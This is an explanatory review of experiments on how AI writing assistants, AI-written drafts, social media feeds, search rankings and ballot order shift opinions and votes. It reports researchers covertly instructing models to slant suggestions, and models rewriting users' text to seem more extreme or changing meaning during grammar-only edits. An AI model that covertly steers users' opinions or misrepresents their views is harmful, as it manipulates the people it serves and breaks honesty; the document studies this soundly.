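*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues as the first to show that writing with an AI tool can sway a person's opinion. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds of them had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About a second and a half after a writer paused, grey text appeared letter by letter at the cursor. The writer could accept it one word at a time, ask for a different suggestion or keep typing.

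To keep the assistant on one side, the researchers first placed a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). But when participants argued strongly for the other side, the model continued their argument instead, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary autocomplete tool has no such instructions, and if it behaves as GPT-3 did, it will mostly continue the case the writer has begun to make.

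Independent judges scored each sentence in the posts −1 if it called social media bad for society and 1 if it called it good. The posts moved 0.29 towards the assistant's side on this scale. In standardised terms, that is more than twice as far as opinions moved in the later survey. Most participants did not let the tool write for them. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the tool.

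Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant agreed with participants, 10% denied that its suggestions were reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% when it disagreed with them.

At the end of the survey, the researchers asked people what they had thought about social media *before* the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' answers about the same, but the treatment shifted them by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants may have revised their memory of their old opinion to fit the new one, or may have wanted to seem consistent. Any comparison between people who agreed and disagreed with their assistant, including the one above, relies on those answers and is therefore only approximate.

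Waldron reports that the team got a similar result on a second topic and did not yet know how long the effect lasts.

### Standardised tests, the death penalty and three other topics

The 2023 experiment did not record participants' earlier opinions, and its control group saw no arguments, so the information in the suggestions could have caused the shift. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 study.

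*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experimental designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote unaided. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated subjects to disguise the purpose.

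Answers ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone, a difference of almost 12.5% of the scale's length. That is a large shift for such an inconspicuous suggestion, given that the slanted AI summaries in the search-page experiment moved attitudes by about 8% of their scale, although the topics and questions differed. The shift is an average, so it could mean that about half the group moved one step, such as from "not sure" to a mild yes, or that everyone moved about half a step. Because the suggestions took only one side, the comparison also includes any effect of simply having an assistant.

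The fixed list moved opinions less than the suggestions did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant shifts opinions partly by getting people to put slanted views into their own writing. This is plausible, but the list differed from the suggestions in other ways too. Participants saw the list once, before they began writing, and may have skimmed it. The suggestions fitted the sentence in progress and kept appearing at the cursor until shortly before the final questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes more cautiously that the added information does not fully explain the effect.

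In the second experiment, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote anything. Each person then wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

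People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the position it favoured, while the control group did not. This is better evidence than the first experiment provides, because it compares each person with their own earlier answer. Few people will remember exactly which number they ticked weeks ago. The topics matter too, because many Americans already have a view on the death penalty, and in the search experiments the effects shrank sharply when people knew the subject.

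### People who accepted nothing

Suggestions may influence even people who ignore them. In the first experiment, roughly 30% of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its text, and their opinions were also closer to the assistant's. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough".

This claim is weaker than the main result because participants were randomly assigned to see suggestions or not, but chose for themselves whether to accept any. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) warns that researchers distort their estimates when they split participants by something the treatment could have affected.

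Suppose the suggestions had no effect, and the average opinion of testing was 3.0 with or without them. People who turn down help with an essay may be confident writers who did well at school, and they may like tests more than most, with an average of 3.4. Anyone comparing them with the whole control group would then mistake the 0.4-point difference for a shift in opinion.

The comparison could also err in the opposite direction. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing included many opponents of testing, and the comparison would understate how far that group moved. The comparison alone doesn't show which error was larger.

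The overall shift does not have this problem, because it includes everyone who saw suggestions. If the 30% did not move at all, the others must have moved by nearly 0.7 points, which is large but possible. In the second experiment, the researchers can check this better by comparing the earlier and later answers of people who accepted nothing. They still cannot know which members of the control group would have refused every suggestion. A clean test would show everyone the suggestions and disable the accept key for a randomly chosen half.

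One argument in the 2023 paper has a similar problem. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether people had accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. Posts by the fastest writers leaned 0.38 towards the assistant's side, and posts by people who took four to six minutes still leaned 0.20. The researchers take this as evidence that convenience does not explain the whole effect. They are probably right, but people chose their own pace, and the assistant may have affected it.

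### Warnings that did not work

Before writing, some participants in the second experiment read a warning that the assistant was biased. Others were told right after writing. Neither message reduced the shift. Science News compares the warning to the small print under ChatGPT, which says it can make mistakes.

Warnings worked better in the search experiments, where alerts naming the favoured candidate cut the effect of slanted rankings by almost half. One likely reason is that readers who distrust the top results can scroll down to others. A writer with a one-sided assistant has no other suggestions to choose from and must rely on their own thoughts, which the assistant keeps interrupting. The search labels also appeared beside each result, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that writing tools may similarly need a warning with each suggestion.

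The experiment was also too small to show that neither warning worked. Its 1,097 participants were split into at least four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, early warning, late warning), which averaged at most about 275 people each. If changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about one point, groups of that size would usually reveal a reduction only if it was at least 0.24 points, or about half of the shift, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

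A warning about bias also reveals what the researchers are studying. It might make some people resist the suggestions and lead others to give the answer they think the researchers expect, and the two reactions would cancel out. Mummolo and Peterson found that people rarely change their answers after learning a study's hypothesis, which makes this less likely, but they tested ordinary surveys, not essays.

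### What happens after the essay

Demand effects probably weren't the main cause of the shift. The distractor questions hid the study's purpose, and most participants who saw suggestions thought the suggestions were balanced, so they had no obvious cue about which answer to give.

A wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. A person who has just written five sentences in favour of testing may feel foolish ticking "no" a few minutes later, whatever they privately think. The researchers measured only short-term effects, and a survey straight after the essay cannot distinguish a changed opinion from a wish to match the essay. A survey a month later could. The closest evidence is the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which 60% of a shift in opinion about social media remained after three weeks. Chatting differs from writing, so this is a weak basis for predicting how long the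 effect of writing suggestions would last.

The slant was also deliberate and heavy. With a milder slant, writers would see arguments from both sides while writing an essay, and the shift would presumably be smaller. No published experiment has measured how much smaller by varying the strength of the slant.

### Why writing might change a mind

Psychologists knew long before AI that writing an argument can make the writer more favourable to it. Williams-Ceci lists three explanations but says the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

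According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict. Someone who has written in favour of testing while doubting it can relieve the discomfort by doubting it less. In self-perception theory, which doesn't depend on discomfort, people who are unsure what they think infer their opinion from what they have done, much as an observer would. According to the third explanation, biased scanning, someone who has spent ten minutes on arguments for one side remembers those arguments first when giving their view in a survey.

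*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a classic type of experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after being reminded that taking part was voluntary. Others were simply told to write one, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Dissonance theory predicts that opinions will change most in the first group, because people who feel forced have an excuse for what they wrote and so feel less conflict.

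Writing against their own view shifted people's opinions, compared with writing a neutral essay, but reminding them of their free choice made no significant difference. This is hard to explain with dissonance theory. It is also hard to explain with self-perception theory, since people who write something on instruction learn little about their own beliefs from it. The result fits biased scanning better, because arguments come to mind just as easily whether or not the writer chose to make them.

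This doesn't settle the question for AI suggestions. People who received the plain instruction may still have felt free to refuse. Participants in the AI experiments were also giving their own views rather than arguing against them, so they had less reason to feel dissonance. Still, the replication shows that writing can move opinions under conditions where, according to the best-known explanation, it should not.

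Jakesch and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that people were convinced by good arguments in the suggestions. They doubted that this fully explained the effect, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence and persuasion should build up gradually. That reasoning is shaky, since the first sentence often contained the assistant's own words and could lean its way before the writer had changed their mind. The weaker effect of the fixed list in 2026 is better evidence for their doubt.

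### What the writer thinks about next

*Reactive Writers*, by some of the same researchers, gives a more detailed account of how this might happen. They had 19 people write with a slanted assistant, then interviewed each person while replaying their session on screen. They also reanalyzed 1,291 of the writing sessions from 2023.

Writers usually begin by searching their memory for something to say. When participants using the assistant paused to think, a suggested sentence appeared and they started judging it instead. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. They accepted a sentence as long as they didn't disagree with it. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Two others said that after a few sentences they came to trust the assistant and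 started accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

In the session logs, participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% faster. Suggestions were on their screens for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session.

The suggestions also affected what people wrote for themselves. If a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic such as bullying, the odds that the topic appeared anywhere in their essay were about four times as high. Even without the accepted text, the odds were 1.65 times as high. This could explain how a suggestion might influence someone who rejects it, since they might delete a suggested sentence about bullying and then write their own on the same topic.

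But a suggestion continues what the writer has already typed, so someone who was going to write about bullying anyway will get suggestions about bullying. This would produce the same odds ratio even if the suggestions had no influence. The researchers say their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connecting with people around the world.

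This account fits well with biased scanning, since people who have just spent several minutes writing about the harms of social media will have those harms in mind when they take the survey. It also allows for the opposite reaction. Two of the 19 participants were so irritated by suggestions they disagreed with that they argued against them. If enough users reacted this way, the tool's average effect would be smaller.

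### Evidence from outside the group

No independent team appears to have published a test of whether autocomplete suggestions change attitudes, either as a replication of these experiments or as a null result. The closest is probably the experiment by Velez and colleagues, which also concerned social media. Its effect of 0.168 standard deviations is close to the 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found, but its participants chatted with a chatbot instead of writing an essay.

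There is independent evidence that a tool's slant gets into people's *text*. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. Half read about a man and half about a woman, and the biographies in each pair differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone. Others had to consult a chatbot at least three times, and the researchers had secretly instructed some of these students' chatbots to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. An automatic classifier counted the sentences that described the person as independent, ambitious or successful. The table gives the share of such sentences in essays about men minus the share in essays about women.

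| Chatbot | Gap when the chatbot wrote alone | Gap in the students' essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.7 points |
| Neutral | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Slanted | 34.3 points | 24.2 points |

The gap in the students' essays was about 70% as large as the gap in the slanted chatbot's own essays. Nearly all of the change came from students describing women as less ambitious, and they also recommended stereotypical jobs more often. Essays written with the neutral chatbot showed a smaller gap than essays written without a chatbot, but with about 20 essays in each cell, this difference could be chance.

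Hossain and colleagues also discuss an earlier German experiment in which suggestions did not make students' peer reviews more biased. They point out that the assistant's suggestions had no measurable gender bias for students to pick up. Their own study measured only what students wrote. A student could have followed the chatbot's suggestions for one essay without changing their beliefs about women and work.

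### Drafts that people leave alone

Many people now skip the half-finished sentence and ask for a whole draft. The draft then works like a default.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how often people keep text that an AI writes for them. They asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For every proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked the participant to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

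Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and a typical edited paragraph stayed about 96% the same. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident and slightly less angry. Nobody had told the models to take a side, and all three had similar effects. Ratings moved most, by an average of 10.5 points, when the model had received only the numerical rating, compared with 4.8 points when it had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it.

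Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that the AI versions made those impressions less accurate. The comparison tested whether the AI had distorted the writers' views or whether their own paragraphs may have undersold them, as about half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion *better*. Writers also disliked the idea of a tool making them seem more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average.

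The opinions people express can therefore change while their private opinions stay the same. Suppose 100 people write to their member of parliament about a new tax, 50 for it and 50 against, all using AI drafts. If each letter reads as 4.5 points more extreme than its sender's view, the two camps will look 9 points further apart than they are, even though nobody has changed their mind. The average position stays the same. A slanted tool would move the average as well, as one did with the posts about social media in 2023.

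AI help does not always make people look more extreme. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 100 Americans on whether money leads to happiness. People who relied heavily on a chatbot for their essay were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. This is a relative figure, and the 27 heavy users chose how much to rely on the chatbot, perhaps because they had no firm view. The task also differed from the one used by Röttger and colleagues, who gave the model the writer's position, for which it wrote a forceful case. A model that receives only an open question may well hedge.

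Asking for less help reduces the problem but does not remove it. Abdulhai and colleagues had three AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections, the revisions changed the meaning. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The corrected version dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The researchers measured overall meaning using a numerical representation of each text, which probably also reflects style, so examples like this one are more convincing than the averages.

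Disclaimers did little here either. In a test with another 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues told some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers did not edit significantly more or prefer the AI version significantly less. Each group had about 170 people, so the researchers could have missed a change of several percentage points.

Distorted drafts might also influence the people who read them. In a follow-up with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points for the paragraphs that AI had distorted most and close to zero for those it had distorted least. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the distortion itself persuades readers. But their main study found that AI distorts weak writing more than strong writing, so the most distorted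 paragraphs probably also had the weakest originals, which would be easy to improve on.

The researchers also tried to make the drafts more faithful to the writer's position. An instruction to preserve that position made no significant difference, but generating several drafts and using a trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. The chosen drafts also sounded less confident and less clear, and writers preferred them to their own paragraphs 49% of the time, down from 59%. A company that used this method would therefore risk making its drafts less popular.

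## Feeds and ballots: what experiments on real users and real votes found

Most of the shifts described so far appeared within minutes of people reading or writing something a researcher had assigned. In ordinary life, people scroll past most posts, hear about politics from many other sources and may not vote for weeks. Several teams have therefore changed the feeds on people's own accounts for one week to three months, and others have measured effects in voting records. They generally found much smaller effects than the laboratory studies did, and sometimes detected none.

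### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with a group of academics to run experiments on its users. One experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the algorithm that normally selects and orders posts with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. It ran from 24 September to 23 December and, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram, used data from more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

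People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, how far apart people were on the issues, or affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party.

A second experiment covered 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts from friends, pages and groups that shared each user's politics lower in the feed. These sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. None of eight preregistered measures of attitudes changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them, whereas a few minutes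 with a slanted writing assistant had moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

One likely reason is that Facebook users see little politics. Only 6.9% of what a typical user saw was political. People in the control group saw about 267 posts a day, which suggests roughly 18 were political. About ten of those would have come from like-minded sources, so the experiment probably removed only three or four political posts a day.

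Neither experiment changed the feed to favour one side. Nyhan and colleagues showed conservatives less from conservative sources and liberals less from liberal ones, so any effects on the vote could have cancelled out. The results are good evidence about polarization but weak evidence about what a feed that favoured one candidate would do.

### Five weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks without the platform.

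Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from −0.062 to 0), but the reduction was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They could rule out effects on turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

To measure vote choice, the researchers scored a reported vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026 (interval from −0.046 to −0.005), equivalent to 13 people in every 1,000 switching from Trump to Biden. It lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 1.2 points. This result also missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People's opinions of Trump barely moved, and that small change would predict less than a third of the shift in votes, so any real effect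 is probably smaller than 1.2 points. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on the vote.

Deactivating an account removes everything at once, including advertisements, friends' posts and the algorithm. Five weeks of exposure to all of it seems to have moved the vote by a point at most, whereas five minutes with slanted search results moved Americans' choice between two Australian politicians by almost 19 points. But the small deactivation effect is not an upper limit on what a deliberately tilted feed could do. Facebook users in 2020 saw material from both sides, whose effects would partly have offset each other, and five weeks away cannot undo the effects of years of earlier use.

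### The emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm during the chronological-feed experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group, which kept the normal feed, therefore did not have the normal algorithm throughout. The experiment's published report did not mention this problem.

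Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day. If the emergency measures caused that whole fall and had been in force throughout the experiment, the share under the usual algorithm would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed. But only slightly more than half of the experiment took place after election day, so the 40.9% figure probably needs a smaller correction. Any correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

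The consequences for attitudes are harder to work out, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm. The usual algorithm might have affected people more, and switching it off might then have made a visible difference. This objection applies less to the experiment with like-minded sources, because both of its groups kept an algorithmic feed, but that experiment also took place during an unusual few months on Facebook.

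According to Courthouse News, Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said the researchers had not discussed the measures widely. The original team agreed that readers should not apply its results to the algorithms Meta used at other times. Bagchi and colleagues add that preregistration cannot solve this kind of problem, since platforms do not disclose when they change their algorithms. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis, but Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that the company was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods.

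### Hostile posts on X

Two later teams studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help, and both found that users' attitudes shifted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025.

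In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used the extension for ten days. An AI model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The researchers left the feeds alone for three days and then changed them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts.

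The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 points warmer (95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 points colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but two experiments in which opposite changes had opposite effects are more convincing than one. About 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

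Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to three or more years of growth in American polarization. The shifts are smaller than that suggests, because polarization has grown slowly. Allcott and colleagues cite an average increase of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978.

The first treatment cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%, while the second raised it by only 23%, yet the effects were about equal. Adding hostile posts may matter more than removing them, but the intervals are so wide that this could be chance. The researchers did not test whether the change in feelings lasted. Participants reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but these did not show up in the final survey.

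### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking X was using, whereas Piccardi and colleagues designed their own. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for an average of seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

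| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a person's priorities that are Republican ones, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (−1.2 to 3.1) |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (−3.6 to 1.6) |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (−3.9 to 2.3) |

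(The intervals in the last column are approximate, calculated from the published p-values.)

When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed opinion by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility towards the other party.

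An effect of 0.12 is smaller than the effects of slanted writing assistants and AI summaries in the laboratory, but more than three times the effect of using a chatbot that covertly argued a case for eight weeks. That chatbot rarely had a chance to raise its topic, while about half of the posts in these X feeds were political.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a conservative tilt because the algorithmic feed differed from the chronological one in several ways. It contained more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), far fewer posts from news organizations (11.3% against 26.7%), and more posts from political activists on both sides. Any of these differences could have contributed to the shift.

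### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. X's algorithm shows users posts from accounts they do not follow. Users who like these posts may follow the accounts, whose posts then appear in their chronological feed as well. Switching the algorithm off does not undo those follows.

The data fit this explanation. People who had the algorithm switched on became 3.7 points more likely to follow at least one conservative account (0.5 to 7.0). The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds also grew by 9.0 points (2.6 to 15.5). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed. A change of mind could also last without changes in whom people follow, since people do not return to their old opinion merely because the posts that changed it have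 stopped.

The averages are also what we would expect if the algorithm shifts people once and they then stay where they are. After seven weeks, 40.9% of people newly switched to the algorithm lacked a positive view of Zelensky, almost the same as the 41.0% among people who had used it all along. The figure was 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. The other two questions show much the same pattern.

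People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news than typical users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who reject a default may also differ in personality and may react differently to the same posts. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for a random half of these users and later switch it off for a random half of that group.

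The same reasoning applies to the Meta experiments. Facebook and Instagram users had already been using algorithmic feeds before 2020, so the researchers could only switch the algorithm off. Their null result is compatible with an earlier effect that persisted, but it is not evidence of one. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. They warn that an increase might have had a larger effect.

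Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they removed hostile posts, including those from accounts that people already followed. A chronological feed leaves those posts in. Politics also made up 32% of the posts their participants saw, a far higher share than Facebook users saw, partly because the researchers had screened out people whose feeds contained very little. This difference may explain as much of the contrast between the X and Facebook results as whether the algorithmic feed was switched on or off.

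### A third of a point in 61 million people

None of these studies could have detected a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point in how people voted. An earlier Facebook experiment, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), detected a shift that small in turnout. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, about 60 million users saw a reminder to vote with photos of up to six friends who had clicked the "I Voted" button, 611,000 saw the reminder without the photos, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

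The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with photos than among those who saw no reminder (95% confidence interval roughly 0.06 to 0.72). The reminder without photos had an estimated effect of 0.00, so the photos of friends seem to have caused the increase.

An experiment with 1,500 people, a common size in this field, would have had a margin of error of about five points, too large to detect this effect. Even with millions of participants, the interval is fairly wide because precision depends on the smaller of the two groups being compared. In their 2012 repeat, Jones and colleagues could match 14.5 million people who were assigned the messages but only 150,000 who were not.

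Bond and colleagues estimate that the reminder brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The second figure is less certain because it is based on an increase of 0.224 points per close friend who saw the reminder, and chance alone could have produced up to about 0.174. But Jones and colleagues also found that the effect spread, with about 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 through friends. Laboratory experiments miss this influence because they treat each participant in isolation.

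The reminder openly asked people to vote and did not favour a candidate, so it is not a measure of hidden persuasion.

### The order of names on the ballot

Ballot order is a nudge that affects which candidate people choose, and its effect can be measured in official vote counts. Someone has to be listed first, and every voter sees the order when choosing. Position carries no information about the candidates, so any advantage it gives is purely an effect of order. In the search experiments, that effect was hard to separate from differences in what people read. Some states randomize the ballot order, so their ordinary elections can serve as experiments.

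Since 1975, California has used a randomly drawn alphabet to order candidates' names in statewide contests. It rotates the names from district to district, so a candidate comes first in some districts and lower in others. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008), Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai analyzed the state's elections from 1978 to 2002. They found no detectable effect on major-party candidates in general elections. In primaries, where party labels do not help voters choose, coming first generally gave major-party candidates an extra one to three percentage points. In nonpartisan contests, the gain was about three points.

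Darren Grant's *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge* (2017) found larger effects in Texas, which randomizes the order separately in each county. Grant studied 24 contests in the 2014 primaries and runoffs. In little-known contests, such as those for judgeships, moving from last place to first raised a candidate's share of the vote by nearly ten points. The effect was much smaller in a few prominent races. Part of the gap between the two states may exist because Grant compared first place with last, which will usually show a bigger difference than comparing first with all other positions.

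Voters who know the candidates or can see their parties seem to pay little attention to the order of names on the ballot, while voters with nothing else to go on are more easily swayed by it. The ranking experiments followed the same pattern, with a much smaller shift among Indians choosing in their own election than among Americans judging Australian candidates they didn't know.

Ballot order may still affect some voters in a prominent race even when a study finds no effect. If 5% of voters had no preference and the order moved 10% of them, the total would shift by only half a percentage point, which is hard to detect but could decide a close race. Ballot order is also a poor guide to the effect of suggestions that carry information, because voters can learn something new about a well-known candidate from a search result, a summary or a post, but not from the order of names.

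## Are deployed systems tilted, and who can see it

California draws lots to decide whose name comes first on a ballot, but search engines, feeds and chatbots choose what comes first by methods that outsiders cannot inspect. These systems can push an election in one direction only if their output favours one side. Most of the experiments described so far don't show whether it does, because the researchers added the slant themselves. To find out, researchers have to audit real products by collecting their actual output and measuring how far it leans.

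### Measuring the tilt of a results page

One search on one computer is not enough to show whether a search engine is tilted, because search engines adapt results to a user's location and history and constantly test different versions of a page on different people. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, therefore ran automated browsers from several US states before the 2024 election. In each place, 20 browsers entered the same query at the same moment, so that one unusual page could not distort the findings. The browsers deleted their cookies after each query to limit personalisation.

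The next step is to label each result. Makhortykh and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets from extreme left to extreme right. This takes little work, but it gives every article from an outlet the same label, so a New York Times article that criticises a Democrat is labelled the same as the rest of the paper.

In *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022) took the top ten news results from Google and Bing on 57 controversial topics and had people label whether each article supported or opposed a proposition. Neither search engine favoured support or opposition overall. But when the researchers relabelled the same articles as liberal or conservative, both search engines leaned significantly to one side. Both findings can be true because supporting a proposition is a liberal position on some topics,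 such as legal abortion, and a conservative one on others, such as the embargo on Cuba.

Researchers then give more weight to higher results, because more people read them. A common choice is a logarithmic discount:

weight = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

Suppose a page has ten results, six favouring candidate A and four favouring candidate B.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
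| Favours | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Results favouring A make up 60% of the results on the page but have 68% of the total weight (3.08 out of 4.54).

The discount is a convention, though a reasonable one. In the Delft ranking experiment, people clicked each result from the sixth down about a quarter as often as the first, only slightly less than these weights imply. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) used a steeper rule that gives the first of ten results 29 times the weight of the last. Under that rule, A's share of the same page is 75%.

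### One page, three verdicts

Whether 68% counts as a tilt depends on what share A should have had. The table compares the page with three possible baselines, using invented figures for the second and third.

| Baseline | A's neutral share | Verdict on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of the two sides | 50% | Tilted 18 points towards A |
| Available sources (68% of all relevant pages favour A) | 68% | No tilt |
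| Users' demand (75% of readers choose pages favouring A) | 75% | Tilted 7 points towards B |

Gezici and colleagues chose equal treatment as their baseline because many of their questions had no scientific answer and labelling everything the search engines could have shown would have cost too much. Like an equal-time rule, this baseline makes less sense where the evidence is lopsided.

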